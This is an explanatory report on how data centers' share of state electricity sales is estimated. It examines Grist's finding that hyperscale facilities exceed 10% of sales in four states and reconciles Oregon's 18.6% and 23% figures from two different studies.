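# Data centers' share of electricity sales in US states

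## What the finding says and how a state share is calculated

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. US data centers cluster in a few places, so a load that seems modest nationally can be a large part of a single state's electricity sales. The usual measure is the data center share, which is the electricity that data centers in a state use in a year divided by that state's electricity sales. Electricity sales, also called retail sales, are the electricity that utilities deliver to final customers in the state in a year. Utilities report them to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency that publishes electricity statistics.

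On 20 November 2026, Grist, a nonprofit climate news organization, published a set of these shares. *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) found that "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind, account for 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states. Truthdig republished the article as *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* (2026), with a subheading that repeats this finding and adds that the figure for Oregon is "nearly 25%". Grist's own subheading omits the Oregon figure.

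The Oregon figure comes from a different study, which covers data centers of every type and a later year, so it isn't the top of the range in the four-state finding. By the measure used for that finding, Oregon's share is 18.6%.

### Where the percentages come from

Aldern took the numerator from a Harvard-led study published in *Nature Sustainability* the same week. The study's June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), estimated from their electrical capacity that 403 facilities used about 82 terawatt-hours (TWh) between May 2024 and April 2025, or about 1.8% of US electricity consumption. *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states* (McRae, 2026) compared that total with Michigan's annual use.

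Aldern used the 2024 sales that utilities reported to the EIA as the denominator. The text of the analysis, which Fortune also published as *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026), gives shares of 18.6% for Oregon, 15.5% for Virginia and 13.1% for Iowa.

Those are three of the four states. The fourth is probably Nebraska, based on dividing the preprint's state totals by EIA sales. Guidi and colleagues estimate that Nebraska's eight hyperscale facilities use 3.5 TWh. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nebraska Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) lists sales of 35,191,045 megawatt-hours, or 35.2 TWh, which makes the share 9.9%, just under the 10% threshold. But the 3.5 TWh figure is rounded, and the unrounded estimate could be anywhere from 3.45 to 3.55 TWh, which would put the share between 9.8% and 10.1%. Guidi and colleagues also give an average of 0.44 TWh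 per Nebraska facility, which implies a total of 3.52 TWh and a share of almost exactly 10%. Nebraska's inclusion therefore rests on a calculation, not on a percentage quoted from Grist, and whether it reaches the threshold depends on rounding.

| State | Hyperscale facilities in the study | Estimated use (TWh) | Electricity sales, 2024 (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 56 | 11.0 | about 59 | 18.6% |
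| Virginia | 142 | 21.0 | about 135 | 15.5% |
| Iowa | 26 | 7.0 | about 53 | 13.1% |
| Nebraska | 8 | 3.5 | 35.2 | about 10% (calculated) |

The sales figures for Oregon, Virginia and Iowa in this table are also calculated, by dividing the preprint's estimate of data centers' electricity use in each state by Aldern's percentage for that state.

A state's data centers can use a lot of electricity but account for a small share of its sales. OPB's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one US state* (2026) put Oregon second to Virginia in both the number of these facilities and their demand on the grid. Oregon ranks first only when that demand is divided by total electricity sales, because Virginia's utilities sell more than twice as much electricity. The 22 hyperscale facilities in Texas included in the study use 4.6 TWh, more than Nebraska's eight, but their share is around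 1% because Texas consumes about 475 TWh a year. Ohio's facilities use 9.0 TWh, more than Iowa's, but their share is below 10% because the state's sales are far higher than 90 TWh.

Aldern writes that Oregon's data centers use "the equivalent of" 18.6% of the electricity sold. The phrase is worth keeping because the two figures behind the percentage come from different sources. Total sales come from utilities' reports, while data centers' use is an estimate that researchers built from a list of buildings, because the EIA's sales categories do not separate data centers from other customers. The periods also differ, since only eight of the study's twelve months fall in 2024, the year the sales figures cover. Any power a data center generates on site counts toward its electricity use but does not appear in utilities' sales.

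### From megawatts to terawatt-hours

News reports usually give a new data center's size in megawatts, but electricity sales are measured in megawatt-hours, and much confusion about shares starts with converting between the two. A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy, and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour.

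Two further quantities link a facility's megawatts to its yearly use. Facility capacity is the most power that a site's electrical equipment can deliver, including what goes to cooling and other overhead. The load coefficient is the average fraction of that capacity that the site draws over a year. With 8,760 hours in a year, the sum is:

annual electricity use = facility capacity × 8,760 hours × load coefficient

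The average facility in the Harvard-led study has a capacity of 39.9 MW. At full power all year, it would use about 350,000 MWh, or 0.35 TWh. Multiplying by the study's central load coefficient of 0.58 gives about 0.20 TWh, and 403 such facilities would use roughly 82 TWh, the national total. A reader who mistook capacity for average draw would leave out the load coefficient and calculate Oregon's share as 32% instead of 18.6%.

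Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.25 means that for every 100 megawatt-hours the computing equipment uses, another 25 go to cooling, electrical losses, lighting and other overhead. Utilities bill for all 125, so the data center share of sales has to include all 125. Researchers who start from a count of servers must therefore multiply the servers' electricity use by PUE to get the whole building's use. Guidi and colleagues started from facility capacity, which already includes the overhead, so multiplying their totals by PUE would count the overhead twice.

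### Which buildings count

No official threshold separates hyperscale data centers from other large ones. Guidi and colleagues set three conditions. A major cloud or internet company must run the facility, or a landlord that serves such companies on a large scale; its capacity must be in the tens of megawatts; and its buildings must look like those of a hyperscale facility in satellite images and footprint data. They set no minimum floor area because newer sites built for AI can pack far more power into the same space than older cloud facilities do.

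The landlords in the first condition run colocation data centers, which rent out facilities and server space to other businesses (IBM, 2024). Many colocation sites serve numerous smaller tenants and fall outside the study. A third type, the enterprise or internal data center, belongs to a company, university or public body that runs its own servers there. Some buildings fit more than one category. A colocation building that a cloud company fills can count as hyperscale, for example, and two researchers could reasonably classify it differently. Guidi and colleagues excluded cryptocurrency mines because mining uses different hardware and cooling and because other work covers it.

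Guidi and colleagues cite estimates from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, that put the electricity use of all US data centers at about 200 TWh in 2024 and imply about 120 TWh for hyperscale ones. Even a perfect count of hyperscale facilities would therefore miss about two-fifths of the electricity used by US data centers. That proportion will differ from state to state, so multiplying a state's hyperscale share by the national ratio of total to hyperscale use can't establish the share for all its data centers.

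None of these percentages measures AI's electricity use. Oregon's 18.6%, for example, is not the share of the state's electricity that goes to AI, because the same facilities also run cloud storage, online shops, social networks and scientific computing. Operators do not publish how each site divides its work, and Guidi and colleagues could not separate AI from general computing in their data. They cite a market report by the property firm Colliers that says AI is now the main reason for building and expanding data centers, but they also write that public evidence suggests sites specialized for AI were still relatively few. Aldern's article opens with the AI boom, which fairly explains why people are paying attention.

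### One state, several shares

A hypothetical example shows how much a state's share can change with the calculation method. Suppose a state's utilities sell 50 TWh of electricity in a year. Hyperscale data centers use 5 TWh of this, and colocation and company-owned data centers use another 2 TWh. The state's largest utility sells 20 TWh, including 4 TWh to hyperscale sites and 1.5 TWh to other data centers. Power plants in the state generate 62.5 TWh because they also supply neighboring states. A year later, hyperscale data centers use 6.5 TWh, other data centers still use 2 TWh, and statewide sales are 52 TWh.

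| What the electricity use is divided by | Hyperscale only | All data centers |
|---|---|---|
| State electricity sales, first year (50 TWh) | 10% | 14% |
| State electricity sales, second year (52 TWh) | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| Largest utility's sales, first year (20 TWh) | 20% | 27.5% |
| Generation in the state, first year (62.5 TWh) | 8% | 11.2% |

Every number in the table is correct, even though the highest is more than three times the lowest. In a headline, any of them could be called "data centers' share of the state's power."

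Real states show the same spread. Aldern also cites analyses by the economics firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, which put data centers at about 3% of Oregon's electricity use in 2015 and about 23% in 2025. The 2025 figure is the source of "nearly 25%". It differs from the 18.6% in the Grist calculation in two of the ways shown in the invented example, since it includes smaller data centers and comes from a later year in a period of fast growth. The two studies also estimated electricity use differently. The gap of four or five percentage points is about as large as these differences would suggest, so it is no reason to think either number is wrong. But the gap can't be read as growth between two dates, or as the electricity use of Oregon's smaller data centers.

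The gap is wider in Virginia, where the denominators also differ. Aldern compares the state's 15.5% with an estimate by Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. Aldern takes the difference as a sign that the Harvard-led study probably undercounts. The study may well undercount, since the researchers could verify only 403 of the 675 facilities on their starting list, but the 28% is weak evidence of it. Dominion's figure is a share of one company's sales, covers a later year, and includes other types of data centers. If a state's data centers are concentrated in one utility's territory, that utility's share will exceed the statewide share even when both counts are complete.

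Using generation instead of sales as the denominator lowers Nebraska's hyperscale share for 2024 from 9.9% to 9.4%, because the state's power plants produced 37.2 TWh, about 2 TWh more than utilities sold there. The gap between generation and sales can also change from year to year for reasons unrelated to data centers. According to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Electricity Exports from Nebraska* (2026), the state exported 5.5% of its generation in 2024, down from 14.9% in 2023. If the export rate had stayed at 14.9%, with the same sales within Nebraska and the same data center use, generation would have been about 41 TWh and the hyperscale share about 8.5%.

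## Counting facilities: the study behind the four-state finding

The shares that Aldern published are based on estimates rather than meter readings. Guidi and colleagues started from a commercial list of sites, checked them against maps and aerial images, and multiplied each site's electrical capacity by an assumed average level of use. Gaps in the list make the totals too low, and a wrong assumption about use can make them too high or too low.

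The group had first tried to cover the whole industry. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covered 2,132 data centers of all types, 78% of those in the country, between September 2023 and August 2024. The later work kept only the hyperscale ones. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, an earlier draft of the present study, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues explain that they chose very large sites because these are easy to see and follow well-documented designs, which makes estimates more reliable, and because they account for a growing part of the load.

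The *Nature Sustainability* version and the June preprint give the same range for electricity use, 68 to 99 TWh, or 1.5% to 2.2% of US consumption (Dominici 2026, *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*). Edwards (2026), in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, reports the journal version's central figures as 82 TWh and 1.8%. The central estimate of carbon emissions fell from about 45 million metric tons in the preprint to 25.7 million in the journal. The details below of how the group built the inventory and chose its assumptions come from the preprint and its supplement.

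### From 675 sites to 403

According to Dominici, the United States has no public, authoritative list of hyperscale data centers, and operators rarely publish where their sites are or how much power they draw. The group therefore acquired a list from Baxtel, a company that collects information on data centers. The list covered 675 hyperscale facilities, with their operators' names, addresses and coordinates. Baxtel had the power capacity of 397 of them and the floor area of 392. Its researchers use news reports, satellite images, contact with operators and audits of facilities. Eric Bell, a coauthor of the study, works at Baxtel.

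The researchers then matched each entry to a building. They converted every address into a point on a rooftop or at the center of a land parcel, since a point at the curb would fall outside the building. They laid these points over building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and calculated the area of each building whose outline contained a point. Where Baxtel gave a different floor area, they used Baxtel's. Then they looked at high-resolution images of each site and its surroundings, and kept the sites that looked like hyperscale facilities, which usually have large, uniform buildings, often several of similar size, and visible electrical equipment nearby.

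The study included 403 facilities and excluded the other 272. Some addresses had no rooftop or parcel point, and some may have led to a different building on the same campus. Other facilities may have been too new to appear on the map or in the images. This last problem could be large, because the study used OpenStreetMap outlines released on 29 March 2024, a month before the study period began and thirteen months before it ended. A building that went up after the release could enter the sample only if Baxtel already had its floor area. The inventory therefore probably misses new sites, which tend to draw more power, more often than old ones.

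The researchers used satellite images to check entries already on Baxtel's list, a smaller role than some accounts suggest. Edwards writes that the researchers identified the 403 sites using satellite imagery, and Dominici describes the group as having gone "looking from above". National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire* (2026) is closer to the preprint in putting the commercial database first. Checking the images could expose a wrong entry but could not add a facility that Baxtel had missed, so even 675 may be below the true number.

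Images also can't show how much power a building can take. Baxtel supplied that figure for 397 of the 403 sites in the sample. It had capacity figures for exactly 397 facilities on the full list too, so it seems that the sample includes every site whose capacity Baxtel knew, plus six others, and that none of the 272 excluded sites had a known capacity.

For those six sites, the researchers estimated capacity with gradient-boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The model predicted capacity from floor area, climate and balancing authority (the body that matches supply and demand in one region of the grid). In repeated tests, its average error was about 10 MW on randomly chosen sites it had not seen, and 13.5 MW when the researchers held back a whole climate category. Those errors are large for facilities that average 40 MW, but they hardly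 affect the result, because leaving out all six sites only lowers the national total from 81.8 to 81.0 TWh.

Baxtel's capacity figures matter far more. Guidi and colleagues treat each one as the capacity of the whole facility, including cooling and other overhead. If some cover only the computing equipment, the study leaves out those sites' overhead, which at a PUE of 1.25 would add a quarter to their capacity. If others describe what a site will have once it is finished, the study overstates that site's current capacity. The researchers compared capacity with floor area and found an average of about 1,625 watts per square meter, close to the 1,743 in a Goldman Sachs report. They reasonably call this a plausibility check, since it would expose figures wrong by a factor of five but not by a fifth.

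### From capacity to electricity

Guidi and colleagues calculated each site's annual electricity use with the usual formula, capacity × 8,760 hours × load coefficient. At the central coefficient of 0.58, the average facility, with a capacity of 39.9 MW, uses about 203 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 203,000 megawatt-hours, a year. That equals a steady draw of about 23 MW.

The coefficient of 0.58 represents every site running for all 8,760 hours of the year at an average of 58% of its capacity. It is easy to misread as the share of the year that a data center runs, because Guidi and colleagues called it "uptime, or utilization rate" in the earlier draft and National Geographic refers to "operating hours". The formula also counts a full year's use for a site that opened or filled up partway through the year, which makes the estimate for that site too high.

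Since the researchers could not observe how hard any building was running, they calculated everything four times.

| Load coefficient | What it assumes | Average facility (GWh a year) | All 403 facilities (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Conventional servers, in a building designed around the maximum power that manufacturers state | 168 | 67.7 |
| 0.58 (central) | Conventional servers, in a building designed around the maximum power that servers draw when measured | 203 | 81.8 |
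| 0.663 | The average use of a server, applied to the whole building | 232 | 93.5 |
| 0.70 | Many servers training AI models | 245 | 98.6 |

The oldest of the four figures, 0.663, comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, which estimated that hyperscale servers run at full power 48.8% of the time and draw 34.2% of their maximum power while idle. Their average draw, as a fraction of the maximum, is therefore 0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.342, or 0.663. In the earlier draft, Guidi and colleagues applied this number to all 403 sites, calculated a total of 93.66 TWh, and stated that hyperscale data centers used "at least 2.10%" of US electricity.

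On average, a building draws a smaller fraction of its maximum power than its servers draw of theirs, because engineers size its electrical equipment for the hottest days, add a safety margin, and often leave room for servers not yet installed. Guidi and colleagues cite modeling by Newkirk and colleagues, which found that using the servers' fraction for the whole building overstates the coefficient by about 9 to 18 percentage points.

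The other three coefficients come from the same modeling. Newkirk and colleagues calculated 0.48 for conventional servers if designers plan around the manufacturers' stated maximum power, and 0.58 if they plan around the lower measured maximum. The equivalent figures for facilities that train AI models were 0.62 and 0.75, and Guidi and colleagues' 0.70 lies between them. Guidi's group kept 0.663 mainly to allow comparison with older estimates, and says that it probably overstates the load.

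Changing the central coefficient lowered the national total by about 12 TWh, more than the study's entire estimate for Oregon, even though the inventory was the same 403 facilities. The revision was sensible, since the reasoning about building design is sound, but it shows how much the total depends on judgment.

A few figures in the preprint's supplement seem not to have been updated when the coefficient was revised from 0.663 to 0.58. The supplement lists the median facility's annual use as 209 GWh. The earlier draft's median capacity of about 36 MW gives that figure at the old coefficient, but only about 183 GWh at the new one. The supplement also assigns 5.3 TWh to hyperscale sites on the main Texas grid, which is more than the 4.6 TWh total for the whole state, even though that grid lies entirely within Texas. At the old coefficient, the state total would be 5.3 TWh. Neither discrepancy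 affects the state shares, but 183 GWh is the better figure for the study's typical facility.

### How good is the evidence for 0.58?

Guidi and colleagues tested their central coefficient with a second calculation. They started again from servers, this time assuming that a busy server draws 85% of its stated maximum, which lowers the average from 0.663 to 0.59. They multiplied this by the PUE typical of the local climate, to add cooling and other overhead, and divided by 1.30, to allow for the safety margin and spare capacity in a building's electrical equipment. The results ranged from 0.54 on the cool Pacific coast to 0.64 in Texas. The average weighted by electricity use was 0.59, almost exactly the central value.

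That agreement is weaker support than it looks. Guidi and colleagues call the 1.30 margin "illustrative". A margin of 1.20 would raise the average from 0.58 to 0.64, and Oregon's share from 18.6% to 20.5%. The test and Newkirk and colleagues' modeling also both rely on the Berkeley laboratory's server figures, so an error in those figures would affect both results. Guidi and colleagues present the test as an order-of-magnitude calibration and say that 0.58 is not a measurement.

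Still, the range of 0.48 to 0.70 looks reasonable for the country. An average of 0.70 would require a large share of data centers to be training AI models, and according to the preprint, such specialized sites were still few during the study period. An average well below 0.48 would mean that companies were leaving more than half of their expensive electrical equipment idle, which is more than even cautious design would explain.

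The conclusion that hyperscale use has grown a great deal holds at any of the four values. According to National Geographic, the last estimate in a scientific journal was 23 TWh for these facilities in 2018, and the new range is about three to four times that. Some of the difference may come from method, since the older study worked from floor space and did not check its sites against satellite images.

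The range is less reliable for a single state. Across 403 facilities, those that use more electricity than assumed partly offset those that use less. These differences cancel out much less in a state with eight facilities, particularly if one or two companies own most of them and run them the same way.

### Electricity use by state

The next table gives the study's state totals. The low and high columns show each central estimate scaled by the ratio of the coefficients, and the last column shows the average capacity of a site, calculated by working backward through the formula.

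| State | Facilities | Central estimate (TWh) | Low (0.48) | High (0.70) | Average capacity per facility (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 142 | 21.0 | 17.4 | 25.3 | 29 |
| Oregon | 56 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 39 |
| Ohio | 38 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 47 |
| Iowa | 26 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 53 |
| Texas | 22 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 41 |
| Nebraska | 8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 86 |
| All other states | 111 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 31.0 | 46 |
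| Total | 403 | 81.8 | 67.7 | 98.6 | 40 |

The published paper's figures for the four largest users are the same after rounding. OPB gives Oregon's as 11.1 TWh instead of 11.0. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa together account for 59% of the total.

The number of facilities is a poor guide to how much electricity a state's data centers use. Virginia has 35% of the sites but uses 26% of the electricity, because its average site is smaller than the national average. Nebraska's average site has about three times the capacity of Virginia's. Each of Nebraska's eight sites accounts for about an eighth of the state's total, so the state's estimate is unusually sensitive to an error about any one site.

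### Does the 10% finding hold up?

Aldern's percentages use the central coefficient. A state's share is proportional to the coefficient, so readers can easily recalculate the four-state finding under the study's other assumptions.

| State | 0.48 | 0.58 (central) | 0.663 | 0.70 | Coefficient at which the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15.4% | 18.6% | 21.3% | 22.4% | 0.31 |
| Virginia | 12.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 0.37 |
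| Iowa | 10.8% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 0.44 |
| Nebraska | about 8% | about 10% | about 11% | about 12% | about 0.58 |

Oregon and Virginia are well above 10%. Oregon would fall below 10% only if its data centers ran at less than a third of their capacity on average, and nothing in the modeling suggests average use anywhere near that low.

Iowa's share is above 10% in all four cases, but by less than a percentage point in the lowest. If its facilities ran at 0.48 of capacity and Baxtel had overstated that capacity by 9%, the share would fall just under 10%. Both errors would have to lower the share at once, so Iowa's place on the list is likely but not certain.

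Nebraska, if it is Aldern's fourth state, is very close to the 10% threshold and falls below it at any coefficient noticeably lower than 0.58. The inventory matters just as much, because an average Nebraska site accounts for about 1.25 percentage points of the state's electricity sales. The true share is above 11% if the researchers missed one such site, and below 9% if they wrongly included one or if one was still mostly empty during the study period.

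The ranking stays the same if each region has its own coefficient, as in the group's climate test. The coefficients are about 0.54 for the two northwestern grid regions where most of Oregon's sites are, 0.60 for Virginia's region, 0.56 for Iowa's and 0.58 for Nebraska's. Oregon's share would then be 17.3%, Virginia's 16.0% and Iowa's 12.6%, while Nebraska's would stay at about 10%. The gap between Oregon and Virginia shrinks from three percentage points to a little over one, so Oregon's lead is less secure than it appears from the published percentages.

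The low case supports a count of at least three states above 10%. In the high case, the count could exceed four, since any state with a central share between 8.3% and 10% would also pass 10%. A careful headline would have put the share above 10% in three states and close to 10% in at least one more.

### Are the totals too low?

In the text that Fortune carried, Aldern calls the study's figures "likely undercounts" because the researchers included only facilities they could verify. Guidi and colleagues decline to call their totals a lower bound in the preprint, although the earlier draft had said "at least". They argue that missing facilities lower the totals, but the load coefficient could raise or lower them, and they can't tell which effect is larger.

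The study covers only 403 of the 675 sites on Baxtel's list, or 60%. Its central estimate of their total electricity use is 68% of the roughly 120 TWh that International Energy Agency figures imply US hyperscale facilities used in 2024. That share ranges from 56% to 82%, depending on the coefficient.

These two benchmarks agree reasonably well. The difference between 120 and 81.8 TWh is about 38 TWh, or 140 GWh for each of the 272 missing sites. That is some 70% of the study's estimate for an average included site, and the missing sites could easily be that size. The match is only rough, though, because the agency's number is a rounded estimate and its definition of hyperscale may differ from the study's.

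Unless the 272 missing sites are very small, the central total of 81.8 TWh is too low for all US hyperscale facilities, even under the study's most cautious assumption about load, a coefficient of 0.48. At that coefficient, the 403 included sites used 67.7 TWh, which is 14.1 TWh below the central total. The missing sites would make up the difference if they averaged only 52 GWh each, about a quarter of the central estimate for an included site.

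This argument could fail in two ways. Some of the 272 may not have been operating hyperscale facilities, because the group also dropped sites that did not look like hyperscale data centers or whose status it could not settle. Baxtel's capacity figures for the included sites could also be too high. The paper is therefore right that its total is not a strict lower bound. Aldern's "likely" is also right, because an undercount is much more probable than an overcount at the national level.

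The same can't be said of each state. If the missing facilities were spread evenly, every share would rise by almost half. Nebraska's would be nearly 15%, and any state now at 6.8% or more would reach 10%. But the missing facilities may well be concentrated in a few states, and those in Virginia wouldn't raise Nebraska's share. Dominion's figure of 28% for its own Virginia sales is compatible with a large gap there, but can't be used to measure one because it covers a different set of data centers and customers.

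The study period ended in April 2025, which is another reason to expect higher figures today. In a news release quoted by OPB, Guidi said that companies have since built new facilities and expanded existing campuses, so use in 2026 "could already be substantially larger". That growth would make 18.6% out of date as Oregon's hyperscale share in late 2026, but not an undercount for 2024–25.

### What outsiders can check

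Dominici writes that the group's code is public, "so anyone can check our work", which is true of the calculations. The public files contain the code, totals by state and grid region, and made-up facilities with the same statistical pattern as the real ones. Another researcher can use them to run the whole procedure and look for mistakes.

The list of real facilities is not public. The group's data agreement forbids it to release names or coordinates because they are commercially sensitive, although researchers can ask to collaborate. An Iowa official who doubted the state's 7.0 TWh could check the multiplication but could not see which 26 sites were included or what capacity Baxtel had recorded for each. This is a serious limitation because the result depends so heavily on one company's capacity figures, but it is hard to avoid, as the group found no open list it could use instead.

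Dominici adds that the group chose not to rely on technology companies' sustainability reports. This keeps the estimate independent of the companies' accounts, but it also means the estimate is not compared with the electricity use they disclose.

The study's biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with metered electricity. The floor area check and the climate test both compare one estimate with another. Meter readings from a few dozen of the 403 sites would show whether 0.58 is close to the real average and how much the figure varies between operators. They would also show whether Baxtel's figures describe power a site can draw now or power its owner expects to have later. For Nebraska, readings from just eight sites would replace the 3.5 TWh estimate with a measured total, and any difference would matter because the state's share is so close to 10%.

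## Oregon's own inventory: where the figure of nearly a quarter comes from

A second team, from ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, has counted Oregon's data centers using a different database. Its study, published on 17 September 2026, estimated that they accounted for about 23% of the state's electricity sales in 2025. OPB's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026) reported the estimate the same day, and its headline rounded the figure to "nearly one-quarter".

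On 31 July, Wirkkala and Ferreira (2026) presented preliminary findings, titled *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry*, to a committee that advises Oregon's governor on data centers. They put the facilities' electricity use in 2025 at 14.0 TWh. The full report, by Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira (2026), came out in September under the same title. The Lemelson Foundation, a Portland nonprofit, paid for the research. The researchers say they did not set out to judge whether data centers are good or bad for Oregon.

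The 14.0 TWh from July and the 23% from September are consistent. Together they imply electricity sales of about 60.9 TWh in 2025, 2% more than the 59.7 TWh that the EIA's *Oregon Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) lists for 2024. The researchers probably used a provisional sales figure, because the EIA released its annual data for 2025 on 7 October, three weeks after the report. A revision of 1 TWh either way would change the share by less than half a percentage point.

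### What the study counted

Wirkkala and colleagues used a commercial database from S&P Global's 451 Research, which records each facility's status, starting date, location, floor space, type and power. It lists 111 operating data centers in Oregon, with 22.1 million square feet of floor space, and another 32 that are planned or under construction. (The July slides also give a total of 144, one more than those two numbers add up to.)

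Of the 111 facilities, 67 are hyperscale, and these account for about 71% of the floor space. The other 44 fall into four types. Retail data centers rent space to many small customers, and wholesale ones lease large blocks of space and power to major tenants. Telco facilities house equipment for telecommunications and network exchange. Powered shells are buildings that often have their power supply in place before most of their computers arrive.

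S&P classifies a facility by how it operates and how it was developed, with no size threshold, so its hyperscale category may not match those of other sources. The State of Oregon's *Data Centers Overview Presentation* (2026) used a third source, datacentermap.com, which in February listed 123 data centers in the state, about 61 of them hyperscale. Guidi and colleagues listed 56. Some of the difference may come from counting buildings in one list and whole campuses in another.

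Neither inventory is clearly better. Guidi's group dropped the sites it could not confirm, so its inventory is less likely to include false entries but more likely to miss real sites. ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia state that they did not independently verify everything they took from outside sources. Their list is probably more complete, but they relied more than Guidi's group did on the company that compiled it.

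### From computing power to annual demand

Guidi's group began with facility capacity. Wirkkala and Ferreira began one step further in, with installed IT power, which is the most power that a site's computing equipment can draw. They converted it to annual electricity use in five steps:

annual electricity use = installed IT power × utilization × PUE × 8,760 hours × load factor

Utilization is the fraction of the installed power in active use, which is low in a building still filling up. PUE adds cooling and other overhead. The load factor is included because even a full building does not run at its maximum every hour.

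Suppose, with invented values, that a site has 100 MW of IT power, a utilization of 0.80, a PUE of 1.25 and a load factor of 0.75. The equipment in use can draw 80 MW, and overhead raises that to 100 MW. The load factor brings the average down to 75 MW, and over 8,760 hours the site uses 657,000 MWh, or about 0.66 TWh.

The same example shows how the two studies' methods relate. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.25 needs electrical equipment for at least 125 MW. Its average draw of 75 MW is 60% of that, which equals utilization times load factor (0.80 × 0.75). This product corresponds roughly to the load coefficient, which Guidi and colleagues set at 0.58. The equivalent coefficient would be lower in a building whose electrical equipment has a generous safety margin.

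The July slides list the five steps but give no values for utilization or load factor, and they show PUE only as a chart of averages by period. The result is sensitive to all three. For example, if the researchers assumed a utilization of 0.80 but the true value were 0.70, the estimate would fall from 14.0 to about 12.3 TWh, and the share from 23% to 20%.

Utilization and load factor are also easy to confuse. If the database's utilization figures already account for equipment that idles at quiet times, applying a load factor would deduct that idle time twice, and 14.0 TWh would be too low.

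### From 3% to 23%

Wirkkala and Ferreira attribute the rise in data centers' share since 2015 mainly to bigger buildings. Facilities from 2021–2025 have on average more than three times the IT power of those from 2010–2015, and since 2020 total floor space has grown faster than the number of sites. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) improved, but the added computing used far more electricity than that improvement saved.

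The 2015 share is somewhat less certain than the 2025 share. The researchers appear to have reconstructed earlier years from the starting dates in a current database, and their total of 144 facilities excludes decommissioned ones. If the historical series also excludes them, the 2015 share is too low. But data centers that have since closed were probably small by today's standards, so correcting for them would make little difference.

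The version of Aldern's article in Fortune gives the study's estimate that data centers "were associated with approximately 96 percent" of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. Fortune's headline makes a stronger claim, that data centers "account for" the 96%, and the title in the browser tab makes a still stronger one, that they are "driving" it.

A percentage of this kind is normally the increase in data centers' estimated use divided by the increase in total sales. If a state's sales rose by 10 TWh and its data centers' use by 9.6 TWh, the result would be 96%, and everyone else's use would have risen by a net 0.4 TWh. That net change could conceal larger ones, such as households using 2 TWh more and paper mills using 1.6 TWh less. If other customers' use had fallen overall, data centers would have been "associated with" more than 100% of the growth, so the figure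 is not a share in the ordinary sense.

If the estimates are right, the 96% figure means that the rest of Oregon's demand barely grew in total over those five years. Population growth and electric cars added little once other customers' savings and closures are subtracted. The figure doesn't show what would have happened without the data centers. Another industry might have used some of the same grid capacity, in which case sales would still have grown. Some of the growth among other customers might also exist only because data centers brought construction and jobs. Because the 96% is an accounting result, "associated with" describes it more accurately than "driving".

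The 96% also combines an estimate with reported sales, and small errors have a large effect on the remainder. If data centers' use grew by a tenth less than the researchers calculated, their share of the growth would be 86%, and other customers' share would be 14% instead of 4%. Data centers would still have dominated the growth, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody else's demand grew.

### Reconciling 23% with 18.6%

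Guidi and colleagues' published estimate for Oregon is 11.1 TWh. Dividing it by the EIA's figure for the state's electricity sales, 59.7 TWh, gives the 18.6% in Aldern's analysis. (The earlier calculation of Oregon's sales, about 59 TWh, was slightly low because it used the preprint's 11.0 TWh.) The two studies differ in almost every input.

| | Guidi and colleagues | Wirkkala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
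| Facilities | 56, all hyperscale | 111 of all types, 67 of them hyperscale |
| Period | May 2024 to April 2025 | 2025 |
| Starting point | Facility capacity | Installed IT power |
| Electricity use | 11.1 TWh | 14.0 TWh |
| Electricity sales | 59.7 TWh (2024) | about 60.9 TWh (2025, calculated) |
| Share | 18.6% | about 23% |

The change in electricity sales doesn't explain any of the gap, because sales were higher in 2025, which lowers the later share. If 14.0 TWh were divided by 2024 sales, the share would be 23.5%, and the gap would widen from 4.4 to 4.9 percentage points. The 2.9 TWh difference in electricity use therefore still needs to be explained.

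Part of the gap comes from the number of hyperscale sites. Both studies report floor space, which is a better basis for comparison than the counts of 56 and 67. Guidi and colleagues' 56 Oregon sites average 23,000 square meters, for a total of about 13.9 million square feet. S&P's inventory covers 22.1 million square feet, of which 71%, or 15.7 million, is hyperscale. Guidi and colleagues thus seem to include about 88% of the hyperscale space that S&P records. If the remaining space used electricity at the same rate per square foot, adding it would raise the total from 11.1 TWh to 12.6 TWh and close about half of the gap. This assumes that the 56 sites are all among the 67, which no outsider can check.

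The midpoints of the two study periods are eight months apart, which makes a difference of roughly 1 TWh. Oregon's electricity sales rose by 1.7 TWh between 2023 and 2024, according to the state profile and the EIA's *2023 Total Electric Industry- Sales (Megawatthours)*. If data centers accounted for 96% of that growth, as they did on average over the five years, their use was rising by about 1.6 TWh a year, or 1.1 TWh in eight months. Adding this to the 1.5 TWh for extra hyperscale space could count some electricity twice, because some of that space may be in buildings that opened during those months.

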